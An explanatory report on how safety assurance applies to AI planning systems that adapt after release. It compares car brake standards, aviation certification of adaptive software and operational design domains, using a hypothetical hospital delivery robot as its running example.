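# Safety assurance for AI planning systems that adapt after release

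## How products are made safe for users who are not experts

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. Manufacturers, test laboratories, regulators and repair shops do most of this work, largely for non-expert users, who rely on a system but cannot inspect, test or repair it. Nearly every driver, airline passenger and hospital patient is such a user. Engineers have long experience of protecting these people from products whose behaviour stays the same. It is harder to protect them from an adaptive planning system, which takes its goals from its user after release, works out its behaviour afresh for each task and setting, and may also change through learning or software updates. Aviation researchers have studied adaptive flight software for some time, and robots and digital assistants bring the same difficulty to people with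 no technical training.

### The brakes of a car

Conventionally, specialists make a product safe so that its users need little technical knowledge. With a car's braking system, for example, the driver only has to know which pedal to press. Specialists set the system's operating conditions, test it, and in some cases use formal verification (mathematical proof that a model or program satisfies a stated property in every case the proof covers). They also rely on a network of garages, inspections and recalls.

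The US rule for car brakes, *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), specifies the conditions under which its performance figures apply: an air temperature from 0 to 40 °C, wind of at most 5 metres per second, a slope of no more than 1% in the direction of travel, a road surface of stated grip, and tyres at the recommended pressure. Where the rule gives a range, a car must pass at every point within it. Setting these conditions required knowing that load, slope and heat change stopping distance enough to matter, but drivers do not need to know this. The conditions apply only to the test, so people driving at −10 °C depend on whatever margin the manufacturer built in.

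Testers bed in a car's brakes with 200 stops and then run a fixed sequence of tests. In the basic test, the car makes six stops from 100 km/h, and at least one must be within 70 metres. For slower cars, the limit comes from the formula S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V², with S in metres and V in km/h, which also gives 70 metres at 100 km/h. The squared term is the stopping distance at a steady deceleration of about 6.4 m/s². Testers then disable parts of the system. The car must stop within 85 metres with the anti-lock system disconnected, and within 168 metres with one hydraulic circuit ruptured, which requires a deceleration of only about 2.4 m/s². The sequence includes these failures because engineers know how brakes fail, and testers determine whether the car passed by measuring its stopping distance.

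Testing covers only a sample of possible cases, so it can miss faults that appear only when several events happen in a particular order. In *Practical Use of Formal Verification for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ishigooka, Saissi and colleagues looked for one such fault. They wrote a simplified brake system with two controllers, one that responds to the pedal and one that takes over when the car skids, and connected the control code to a simulation of the hydraulics. They required that brake force not rise when the driver is not braking and the car is not skidding, after allowing half a second for the hydraulics to settle. Their tool treated the inputs as unknowns, followed every branch of the program, and tested at each check whether any combination of inputs could violate this requirement.

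If a car skids during hard braking, its skid controller could use more brake fluid than another controller's diagnostic program allows for. The diagnostic program would register the mismatch as a leak and trigger a fail-safe that pulls the pedal, so the car would brake with nobody's foot on the pedal.

The result is valid but narrow. Test drivers had already met this fault in a commercial car, so the team knew what to look for. The team's model treated braking and skidding as either on or off and covered five seconds of driving. The check took nine hours and nine minutes when the inputs could change once a second, and had not finished within a day when they could change every tenth of a second. The half-second figure came from trial and error. *Formal Verification in Model Based Development* instead uses a theorem prover on a hypothetical anti-lock controller, but there too a specialist has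 to write down the property that matters before the proof can begin.

Brakes also wear, so part of the expert's knowledge has to reach the owner after the sale. US federal rules in the eCFR require a lamp in front of the driver to light up when brake fluid runs low or the anti-lock system suffers an electrical failure. The driver can then take the car to a mechanic without having to understand the fault. Some countries also require periodic inspections rather than relying on the driver to do this. Britain's inspection, the MOT, checks vehicles against road safety and environmental standards, according to *MOT testing data for Great Britain* from DVSA, the government's vehicle inspection agency. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, reports in *Brakes and tyres overwhelmingly cause most ‘dangerous’ MOT failures* that a third of cars, vans and small passenger vehicles failed their initial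 test in the year to March 2022, and that brakes accounted for 16.4% of failures.

When the fault lies in the design, the manufacturer recalls every copy. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, recorded 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29,262,623 vehicles (*2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls*, 2026). Dealers do the repair free of charge, according to an NHTSA consumer alert (2026), but many cars never get it. For recalls from 2014 to 2024, the average completion rate in NHTSA's figures ranged from 61.5% to 73.4%, depending on the year. Any comparison between a new kind of product and this conventional arrangement should therefore use the arrangement as it works in practice.

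Car brakes can be made safe for ordinary drivers because a brake has one job and the same brake is fitted to a million cars, so one engineer's list of failures covers them all and every garage can use the same diagnosis. Robot makers have also achieved safety by limiting what the machine does or who may instruct it. *Unifying Principles and Metrics for Safe and Assistive AI* (Srivastava, 2021) gives an example of each. A robot vacuum cleaner takes almost no skill to use because it does so little. An industrial robot typically works in an area that people cannot enter while it runs, and only skilled engineers may change its functions.

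### What a planner does

A planner is the part of a system that chooses a sequence of actions, called a plan, to reach a goal. Suppose a nurse wants an antibiotic in room 12. The goal is a statement about the world, "the antibiotic is in room 12." The antibiotic is now in the pharmacy, and a delivery robot with an empty drawer is at its charging point. The planner has a description of three actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before the action) and effects (what the action changes).

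| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | The robot is at A; the way from A to B is open | The robot is at B and no longer at A |
| Load an item at A | The robot and the item are at A; the drawer is empty | The item is in the drawer and no longer at A |
| Unload the item at A | The robot is at A; the item is in the drawer | The item is at A; the drawer is empty |

Such a description is called a domain model. A planner that searches can work backwards from the goal. To get the antibiotic into room 12, the robot must unload it there, which requires the robot to be in room 12 with the antibiotic in its drawer. That requires loading the antibiotic at the pharmacy, which requires driving there first. The plan is therefore to drive to the pharmacy, load the antibiotic, drive to room 12 and unload it. If cleaners have closed the corridor, the precondition for driving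 that way fails, and the planner looks for a route through another wing.

No programmer wrote either plan. The table does not mention room 12 or antibiotics, and it would work equally well for clean linen in room 30. This generality makes the table useful, but it also causes trouble, because a plan can only be as good as the domain model. The table has no line about medicines that spoil outside a refrigerator, so a plan that leaves insulin in a warm room for six hours would satisfy every precondition in it.

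Some planners use a policy instead of searching through a table. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and it is often a trained neural network. In other planners, a language model writes out the steps. These systems may not represent preconditions and effects in any form that an engineer can read.

A taskable system gets its goals from its user after release, not from its designer. Srivastava's examples are household robots that set the table or do the laundry, and digital assistants that plan a holiday. A brake is not taskable in any interesting sense, because the driver chooses when to use it but can only use it to stop.

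### A delivery robot on the wards

A delivery robot in a hypothetical 40-room hospital illustrates the difference. Nurses send it on 100 deliveries a day, carrying medicines, samples, linen and other items. The manufacturer updates the software every month. The robot also measures how long each corridor takes at each hour and uses those times to choose its routes. After half a year it may avoid the main corridor during visiting hours, though nobody at the manufacturer or the hospital decided that it should. The nurses are non-expert users who can see whether the robot arrives, but little more.

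Even without the updates and the learning, nobody could list in advance everything this robot might do. If it delivers five items to five of 40 rooms on each round, it can visit them in 40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 ways, or nearly 79 million. At 20 rounds a day, it would need more than ten thousand years to try each one once. Most of these rounds don't differ in ways that affect safety. Brake engineers know which differences between stops do affect safety, so they can use a short test sequence to represent millions of stops. For the robot, somebody still has to find out which differences matter, and some depend on the hospital, such as which rooms hold confused patients who might open a drawer, which lift jams, and which drug must never wait in a corridor.

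### The case against relying on conventional assurance

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark noted in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that engineers define the correctness of ordinary software against a fixed and known machine, whereas a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. In *Safety Beyond Verification* (2024), Srivastava and Fainekos developed this concern into an argument about users. Fainekos, who works in research at Toyota, knows the conventional approach from inside a carmaker.

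One argument starts from the claim that in most engineered products "limited functionality yields safety". The designer knows what the product is for, derives the safety properties from that, and checks the design against them. The designer of a taskable system, which takes its goals from users, may not know what those goals will be and is even less able to predict the resulting behaviour. This is true even if the system does not learn, because a planner whose code never changes still computes new behaviour for each new task. Engineers can verify the planner's code at design time, but this does not verify a robot's deliveries, because the instructions that move the robot do not exist until a nurse asks for something.

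Designers can still prove or test properties that must hold whatever the task, such as the robot's maximum speed or acceleration. Car regulation offers a parallel, because a stopping distance means the same thing whoever or whatever applies the brake. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that on June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed amending the brake standard for automated vehicles without manual controls. According to The Brake Report, the proposal drops the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in vehicles that no human can drive, but keeps the stopping distances in full.

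Srivastava and Fainekos call such limits necessary but clearly insufficient, and give the example of a hospital robot that could take critical medication to the wrong room. This could happen if the ward moved a patient from room 12 to room 21 but the order still named room 12. The robot could keep to its speed limit, stop for everyone in its way, satisfy every precondition at every step and unload where the goal requires, and the medicine would still be in the wrong room. A proof about the robot's speed would not prevent this error. Srivastava and Fainekos also raise the harder question of whether staff could count on the robot to deliver a life-saving drug in an emergency.

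The argument also concerns support after the sale. A driver who feels a vibration under braking can go to a local garage, and the mechanic can help because cars have a finite number of parts and are much alike. Robots that adapt to their own hospitals become different from one another. On this view, an engineer has to verify separately that each robot is safe for its ward's task, and the result would not easily transfer to the robot in the next hospital. Without that transfer, the manufacturer loses the economies of scale that pay for garages and recalls.

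The claimed loss of scale seems real for some designs and overstated for others, depending on what adapts and by how much. If a robot learns only a table of corridor travel times, a technician can read the table, check it against timed trips and reset it, while the motors, brakes and scanners remain the same in every hospital. But if learning changes the weights of a neural network that chooses the robot's actions, two robots of the same model may differ in ways that no technician can see.

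Srivastava and Fainekos propose checking repeatedly during use whether a particular user can safely give the system a particular task in particular surroundings, partly by querying the system about its abilities. Conventional assurance checks whether an implementation meets its designers' specification under stated assumptions. Training the nurses more thoroughly would not be an adequate substitute for the repeated checks. Srivastava warned in his earlier paper that if a system only has to be safe in the hands of qualified operators, its maker can respond to any accident by claiming that the operator lacked training.

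### The case for keeping it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that the established principles for dependable systems also apply to AI. They advise engineers to treat AI components as untrusted black boxes, check them from outside, and design the whole system so that no single failure can cause an accident. When a system is built for a specific purpose, people can identify and quantify its potential harms beforehand, and engineers can use that information to decide how much assurance each part needs. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of logistics, which includes the work of a hospital delivery robot.

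This argument is persuasive in the wrong-room case. A hospital pharmacist would quickly recognize that medicine might reach the wrong patient, without having to foresee 79 million rounds. People can also prevent this without understanding the planner. A drawer that stays locked until a nurse scans the patient's wristband would stop the noon delivery to room 12, whichever plan had brought the robot there.

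Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works less well in the emergency case. An outside check can block a bad action, but it cannot deliver a late drug, so a robot that stops safely still harms a patient who needs the drug within minutes. The hospital could sensibly decide never to use the robot in emergencies, but that would be the old method of making a product safe by limiting what it does.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correctness is hard to specify and check for a general-purpose language model that can act in the world. Srivastava and Fainekos accept verified physical limits and monitoring during operation. Both papers are short statements of position without experiments, so neither can show how well its approach would work in a real hospital. *Assured Autonomy*, an earlier paper (2020), takes a position somewhere between them. It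 recommends that engineers verify provisionally, then keep re-validating their assumptions and revising the design.

Much of the disagreement depends on how bounded the system is. Conventional methods, with some additions, seem suitable for a robot that accepts only requests of the form "take this item to that room". If nurses can type any request to a language model that drives the same robot, most of what Srivastava and Fainekos describe applies. The later sections test both views on the hospital robot, one assurance task at a time.

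## Identifying what can change and which evidence it invalidates

Every test result and every proof depends on facts that may change after release, so the first assurance task is to list what can change. A measured stopping distance holds for cars with the same brakes and tyres. If the manufacturer fits different brakes, testers have to measure again. The safety of the hospital robot depends on many more facts, and some of them change without anyone deciding to change them.

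### Four kinds of change

After release, an adaptive planning system can get a new task, face new surroundings, learn during use, or receive an update from its supplier. Each change invalidates a different fact that the engineers knew before release. The examples below use the hypothetical hospital robot.

| Change | Example | Fact lost | Evidence that falls | Evidence that stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
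| New task | A nurse sends a blood sample to the laboratory, when the robot has so far carried only medicines | Which actions the robot will take, and what its load needs on the way | Past deliveries, unless someone can show that this one is like them; the list of hazards, if it left out samples | Tests of the motors, brakes and drawer lock; checks of the planner's code |
| New surroundings | The hospital moves confused patients into rooms 20 to 24 | That the domain model and the list of hazards fit the building and the people in it | Trials with the old room plan; simulations that assumed it | Checks of the planner's code; brake tests, if the floors are the same |
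| Learning during use | The robot's corridor times lead it to avoid the main corridor during visiting hours | The numbers from which the robot chooses its route | Tests of route choice with the old times; results from the same model of robot in another hospital | Tests that do not depend on the route, such as those of top speed |
| Supplier update | The monthly release replaces the planner | That the robot runs the software that engineers assessed | Every test and proof that depends on a replaced part, until someone shows that the change does not affect it | Tests of hardware that the new software does not control differently |

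A new task or new surroundings don't change the robot itself. Suppose an engineer has proved that the planner only returns plans whose preconditions hold in the domain model. The proof is still correct after the confused patients move. But the domain model doesn't include a patient in room 22 who might open the drawer, so a plan can meet its preconditions in the model and still be unsafe.

Conventional engineering handles supplier updates best. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA (the US aviation regulator), summarises the procedure in ARP-4754A, the industry guidelines for developing civil aircraft and their systems. When someone proposes a modification, engineers first analyse how it would affect the original safety assessments, then confirm or correct that analysis after verifying the modified system.

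The procedure starts only when someone proposes a change. A supplier's update comes with a proposal, and a change to the wards probably does too, though the facilities manager handling it may not know that the robot depends on the room plan. Nobody proposes or writes the changes the robot makes by learning, so engineers will assess them only if they arrange beforehand to inspect what it has learned.

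The changes also affect one another. If an update lets the robot drive faster, the corridor times it has collected over six months are too long, and it will choose routes using outdated times until it has measured them again. A supplier who tests the update only on a new robot would miss this.

### What the FAA study examined

The study by Wilkinson and colleagues, who worked at Honeywell and NASA, remains one of the more detailed treatments of software that learns in use, though it is a research report and not FAA policy. Its premise is that safety assurance depends on engineers being able to specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before a system operates. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) state this premise more strictly in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, writing that civil aviation certification is based on the assumption that correct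 behaviour must be "completely specified and verified prior to operation". They saw serious barriers to using either adaptive control or AI software that would take over high-level decisions from pilots. The latter is closer to a planner's work.

Wilkinson and colleagues define an adaptive system as one that measures the results of its own actions, changes its parameters to get closer to a goal, and measures again. Software that looks up a setting in a table by airspeed and temperature does not count, because engineers worked out every entry in advance.

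The robot is adaptive by this definition when it learns corridor times, but not when it plans a way round a closed corridor, since nothing inside it has changed. Yet the study describes non-adaptive systems as picking a prepared response, and the robot doesn't do that either. A planner that doesn't learn therefore fits neither of the study's two categories, and the study's findings are more informative about learning than about new tasks or surroundings.

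The study separates systems that adapt only during development from those that continue to adapt in use. Its example of the first is an aircraft fuel gauge. Developers trained a neural network on data from a detailed model that related sensor readings to fuel level, then froze it. The network agreed well with the training data and separate verification data, but it could still have behaved oddly between the tested points, so the developers showed mathematically that its output there stayed within bounds.

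For a system of this kind, Wilkinson and colleagues want evidence that the training data represent the intended behaviour completely and correctly, and that the network also works on independent data. The safety argument has to cover the whole range of inputs. Engineers must also show that they have disabled the means of learning, so that the system cannot start adapting again by accident. In other respects, the safety concerns are much like those of any fixed design.

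Engineers can predict the performance of a system that learns in use only if they know its learning history. Even a learned parameter restricted to a range can take infinitely many values. Testers also have trouble determining the correct output, because learning has moved the system into a state they cannot observe.

Learning can go wrong even when the software works as designed. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains that once an adaptive controller has removed nearly all of its error, the remaining signal is mostly noise, so the controller either stops learning or learns from the noise. Engineers can add a small disturbance to keep the learning going, which makes control less steady, or switch learning off when the error is low.

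The hospital robot could have a similar problem. Once it starts avoiding the main corridor during visiting hours, it stops measuring how long the corridor takes to travel at those times, so it keeps its old estimate even if the hospital changes its visiting hours. An occasional trip down the corridor would update the estimate but would also put the robot among visitors.

### Why there is no general verdict

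Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that nobody can usefully assess adaptive systems as a class, because they differ too much in what they adapt, when, and how. It is still possible to assess a specific system.

Their examples show that the safety concerns depend heavily on the role of the learning. If a system only estimates a parameter to improve efficiency, the concerns may be minimal. Engineers set a safe range, and a monitor switches the system to a fixed value, such as the midpoint, when an estimate falls outside that range. They must also check that the sudden jump to the fixed value does no harm. Corridor times fit this description well. If the permitted range for a corridor is 20 to 120 seconds and the robot records 900 because a trolley blocked its way, it can use the midpoint of 70 seconds and report the reading to a technician.

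At the other end, some flight controllers set their control parameters directly through learning. Engineers may have no workable range to impose and no earlier setting to restore, so safety may depend entirely on their analysis before deployment. Some control designs have mathematical guarantees that help. A robot that retrains the neural network choosing its actions is closer to this case than to the example of corridor times, and it usually lacks such guarantees.

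The assessor has to ask separately about each part of the robot that learns, because knowing only that the robot learns isn't enough to determine which evidence still holds.

### What happens to the software objectives

To reach a specific verdict, Wilkinson and colleagues checked one example flight controller against DO-178C, the industry standard developers use to show that airborne software meets its requirements. The standard consists largely of objectives for which developers must produce evidence. It replaced DO-178B in 2011 and came with supplements on methods such as formal verification.

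The example controller estimates its parameters on board by supervised learning, comparing the aircraft's actual response with a model of the desired one. The new values take effect only on a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a failure. This is a fairly tractable case. Software that rewrites itself and software that evolves by random mutation were excluded because both seemed extremely difficult to model.

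According to the study's Appendix C, the objective of producing the executable code and loading it onto the flight computer is no harder to meet than for ordinary software. The objectives of following the coding standards, keeping software partitions separate and explaining discrepancies in test results may also be no harder to meet.

The appendix rates some objectives as difficult for this controller but marks none as failed. Its strongest judgement is that tests are likely inadequate to show that the code is correct for all possible behaviour. The right-hand column below shows how the same difficulties apply to the hospital robot.

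| Objective | Difficulty for the flight controller | Equivalent for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Test procedures are correct | Testers have to predict the right result for every learned state | Testers cannot say which route is right without that day's corridor times |
| Tests cover the requirements | Nobody can write cases for all inputs combined with all learned states | A test of one delivery covers only one set of times |
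| Tests cover the structure of the code | Running every branch does not measure how many learned states the tests have reached | The same few lines choose the route whatever the times are |
| The software fits the computer's memory and speed | The worst case depends on what the system has learned | Some sets of times may make the search for a route much longer |
| Code and requirements trace to each other | It is hard to show that the trace includes all intended behaviour and excludes the unintended | No requirement mentions avoiding the main corridor |

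The authors lacked the resources to finish the appendix, and for some objectives they could not tell whether adaptation caused any special difficulty. They add that their controller is deterministic if its starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully known. The hospital therefore has a good reason to store the corridor times with every plan. An engineer could then replay a bad delivery exactly, though the stored times would not have helped anyone predict it.

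Jacklin, of NASA's Ames Research Center, had earlier sorted the guidelines of DO-178B into 25 topics and judged six of them harder for adaptive software: the performance requirements, software requirements, verification plan, test cases, certification plan and software life cycle records. He judged traceability no harder, while the later study by Wilkinson and colleagues found difficulty with it, probably because they were answering different questions. Jacklin lists documents that a developer has to provide, and a traceability document is no harder to write for an adaptive system, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether that document would prove anything.

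Jacklin makes a related point in response to developers who believed that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. He agrees that they could write all the documents, but the standard contains no measure of whether a verification plan is good enough. The FAA and its designated engineers have to judge that, and they had never approved an adaptive flight control system to compare a new one with. He also sees a critical gap in the requirements. Engineers can specify an ordinary controller's stability in numbers, but they often have only a general idea of what they want from an adaptive one. "Adjust sensibly to visiting hours" would be an example of such a vague requirement.

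Wilkinson and colleagues are more optimistic. They think engineers could certify adaptive systems without major regulatory change by limiting at the system level what the software may learn, then relying more on mathematical analysis and less on tests. Their list of missing methods weakens this conclusion. Nobody could sort the learned states into a manageable number of classes or measure how much of the learned state space a verification had covered. Wilkinson and colleagues also had not tried their approach on a real system, though they recommended doing so. The plan is reasonable, but the study doesn't show that it would succeed.

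For planning, they advise that a person or program check the finished plan before the system acts on it, if there is time. A system that has to revise plans in real time needs monitors that detect when a plan breaks a safety or operational constraint, and a fallback for when the planner fails to converge. The hospital robot needs both the check and these real-time safeguards, because it can wait a few seconds before leaving the pharmacy, but a corridor may close while it is on its way. A check can only find violations of written constraints, so the delivery to the patient's old room would pass unless a constraint covered the patient's current location.

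### Frozen and learning systems in aviation rules

Aircraft already use a limited form of adaptation called gain scheduling. Jacklin explains that engineers prepare a set of controller settings for each of many flight conditions, and the flight computer selects a set according to measurements such as airspeed and altitude. The aircraft's behaviour changes in flight, but engineers have verified every set beforehand. The method works when a manageable number of conditions covers everything that matters, but not for a damaged aircraft, because damage can take too many forms. Software that learns in flight is attractive because it might handle such damage, but Jacklin points out that software able to rescue a damaged aircraft could also make a healthy one unflyable.

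A hospital could likewise approve one set of corridor times for visiting hours and another for the night, and have the robot switch between them by the clock. The robot would lose some efficiency, but a technician could test both sets.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, explains that regulators are meant to endorse it as an acceptable means of compliance. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not adapt afterwards. Developers may not use this first issue where a failure would have hazardous or catastrophic effects. The committee excluded online learning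 to limit risk. It plans to add further techniques, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), in a second issue.

The committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

European regulators are also still at the proposal stage. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover data-driven systems that assist people or collaborate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework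 to particular areas of aviation.

AVweb also reports that in June 2026 EASA extended its concept paper, a separate guidance document, to reinforcement learning, advanced automation and symbolic AI. Symbolic AI includes planners that search through a domain model. The extension brings the paper closer to covering machines like the delivery robot, but it does not by itself allow learning in use, because developers can train a policy by reinforcement learning and freeze it before release. In the United States, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the FAA, like EASA, as still developing guidance on how existing safety standards should apply to AI.

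### What freezing the planner buys

The reasons for starting with frozen systems apply to a hospital robot, even though none of these rules do. If the planner is frozen, engineers have tested the same version that runs on the ward, and two robots with the same software, stored data and instructions differ only in their hardware and surroundings. An engineer can reproduce a fault, and a correction for one hospital is likely to work in the next. Freezing the planner therefore restores some of the economies of scale that Srivastava and Fainekos expected adaptive robots to lose.

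Freezing the planner between updates also lets engineers test each version before a nurse depends on it. For example, the supplier could collect data from the wards and retrain the planner every month, so the robot would still learn from use.

A supplier who calls a system frozen may mean only that the weights of its neural network do not change. The hospital should ask what else the robot stores between deliveries, such as the corridor times, and what can alter it. If a language model does the planning, it may also keep notes of earlier requests and read them before it writes the next plan. A nurse who once told it to leave linen outside room 8 could then affect later deliveries, even though the weights have not changed.

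Even a frozen planner computes new behaviour for each new task. A pocket calculator is also frozen, but we trust its answers to sums nobody has entered before because the definition of addition determines every correct answer. Whether a delivery is safe depends on what is being carried and who is in the corridor, and no comparable definition covers every case.

The fuel gauge also had the advantage that its inputs were sensor readings, so its developers could reason about what happened between two test points. A planner's goals do not lie on a scale like this. No delivery is halfway between insulin for room 12 and linen for room 30, and good results for both imply little about a blood sample for the laboratory.

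Freezing therefore addresses changes caused by learning and turns updates into events that engineers can inspect. It does not affect what nurses ask for or what happens in the corridors, so the hospital and the manufacturer have to decide and document which tasks and conditions they will accept.

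## Stating the operating conditions and keeping the system inside them

Makers of automated vehicles write an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions they designed the system for. The US brake rule also lists conditions, but its temperatures and slopes apply only during a test. An ODD applies on every trip, so the vehicle has to detect when a condition is not met.

### Writing an ODD for a vehicle

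The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) quotes the nearly identical wording of ISO 34501. An ODD is the set of conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

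ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery elements are fixed features such as zones, lanes, junctions and road surfaces. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and network connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The standard is mainly for vehicles at levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves only in some conditions. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, so its operational design domain (ODD) would have no limits.

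The standard also defines a target operational domain, the conditions in which people intend to use the vehicle. For the delivery robot, the manufacturer would write the ODD and the hospital would describe the target domain. If the hospital has a ramp with a 6% slope and the ODD covers slopes only up to 3%, the manufacturer and hospital need to find the mismatch before the first delivery, then keep the robot off the ramp or add some protection.

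An operational design domain (ODD) can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another. The writer must also decide how to treat conditions the ODD does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format from the standards association ASAM. A restrictive ODD excludes unmentioned conditions, and a permissive one includes them. Skoglund and colleagues wrote a restrictive example that a computer can check. It accepts lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres, allows clear lane markings and rules out blurred ones. The engineer must state whether traffic drives on the left or the right, because the file has no default. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) uses a shorter notation, in which D means dry roads only and R allows rain and wet roads but not frost.

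Restrictive mode is the safer choice for the robot because it excludes any type of load that nobody listed. But it applies only to attributes that somebody thought to include, so if the ODD doesn't mention wet floors, the robot will drive on them in either mode.

### How many combinations an ODD contains

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents each situation as a list of values, one per attribute. Ten attributes with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations. At one test a minute, day and night, testing them all would take more than 18 years, and another five-value attribute would raise that to about 93 years.

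Excluding values from the ODD greatly reduces the number of combinations. If the ODD keeps three of the five values for each of the ten attributes, 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations remain, about 0.6% of the original number. Some of these cannot occur, and many do not affect safety. The count also depends on how engineers divide continuous ranges such as temperature, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the problem and cannot serve as a test plan.

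### Tests, monitoring and exit

Once the ODD exists, engineers have to derive tests from it, give the system a way to detect when a condition is no longer met, and define what happens then.

ISO 34503 makes the operational design domain (ODD) an input to testing. An ODD might describe a corridor, and a test scenario adds what the people in it do. Engineers can then sort scenarios by whether they fall inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. If a robot may carry up to 20 kg, testers should load it with 10 kg, 20 kg and 25 kg, the last to check that it does not set off when overloaded.

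The ODD does not specify how often each condition occurs, although these frequencies affect the success rate that testers measure. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, and one with the opposite mix measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the figure is 90.7%. Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the ODD. Engineers specify how common each condition is and how conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm completes the model. Testers can then draw a representative sample from it. He demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation. A representative sample will contain few rare conditions, so testers still have to select the rare and dangerous ones deliberately.

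ISO 34503 does not set requirements for monitoring, so designers must decide how to detect when a vehicle is outside its operational design domain (ODD). The vehicle's sensors take readings at several times and places. Together, these readings describe its current operational domain, which a monitor compares with the ODD. A reading takes time and has some error, so the monitor needs a margin. If the vehicle's brakes are adequate on slopes up to 4%, a limit of 3% allows for measurement error.

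According to ISO, no practical operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything a vehicle meets, so designers must build in a fallback for when it leaves the ODD. A car might pull over and stop. A robot that stops in a hospital corridor may block a bed on its way to surgery, so its ODD should specify where it can wait, who collects its load and who may restart it. The robot can also avoid trips that it can predict would take it outside its ODD. If the ODD excludes a corridor from 14:00 and the trip takes six minutes, the robot should not set off at 13:58.

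### Conditions that the robot cannot measure

The robot can measure slope, light, corridor width, signal strength and the weight in its drawer, but not whether the patient in room 9 is confused, whether an order is out of date, or whether the nurse at the screen has understood a warning.

When the robot cannot detect a condition itself, another system sometimes has the information. The ward's patient list, for example, shows who is in room 12, although it is wrong from when a patient moves until somebody records the move. In other cases a nurse can confirm the condition before the robot leaves. If neither source is reliable, the hospital can replace the condition with a broader one that the robot can detect. The robot cannot recognise confusion but can detect its own position, so the hospital could forbid it to open its drawer in rooms 20 to 24. This would also stop useful deliveries to patients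 in those rooms who are not confused.

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* describes a standard under which the manufacturer must supply the ODD and the operator is responsible for staying inside it. That division makes sense if the operator is trained. A nurse cannot check the slope of a ramp or the age of a map, so the hospital should take on the operator's duty.

### Limits on tasks, tools and authority

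A vehicle's ODD can focus on its surroundings because its task hardly changes. The delivery robot, however, may carry clean linen or morphine down the same corridor at the same hour, and specifying the corridor's width and lighting does not distinguish the two tasks. A taskable system therefore also needs limits on what it may be asked to do, which tools and data it may use, what it may decide on its own, and who may give it a task.

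Authority needs its own entry because a system may be able to do things it isn't permitted to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can construct a valid request to a stockbroker but has no permission to place the order. Similarly, the robot's badge may open every door on the ward, though the hospital meant it to use only four.

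A list of permitted tools limits a planner only if the tools are narrow. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) contrasts single-purpose tools with general ones such as a mouse click, which lets an agent do many things on a computer. Engineers know roughly what the robot's planner can do with a tool that calls a lift, but a list entry that lets it operate the hospital's desktop software excludes very little.

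Someone must also check that the stated limits are enforced. For example, if the ODD allows the robot only to read delivery orders but its account can also change them, the read-only limit is not enforced.

### Proposals for general AI systems and software agents

The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) for AI in general predates current software agents. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that nobody can evaluate the risks of a general model without one, because the model has too many possible applications. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf's ODD covers the application, the people involved, how harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data. She used it to organise a risk assessment, not to control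 a system while it runs.

Several 2026 proposals aimed at control call for a separate limit on the permitted degree of autonomy. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the operational design domain (ODD) as a certified subset of the world states an agent could reach. The ODD has five dimensions: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, context such as time and occupancy, governance (who has authorised what, and where), and social norms such as privacy. Inside the ODD, an "autonomy envelope" sets the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may continue before a checkpoint.

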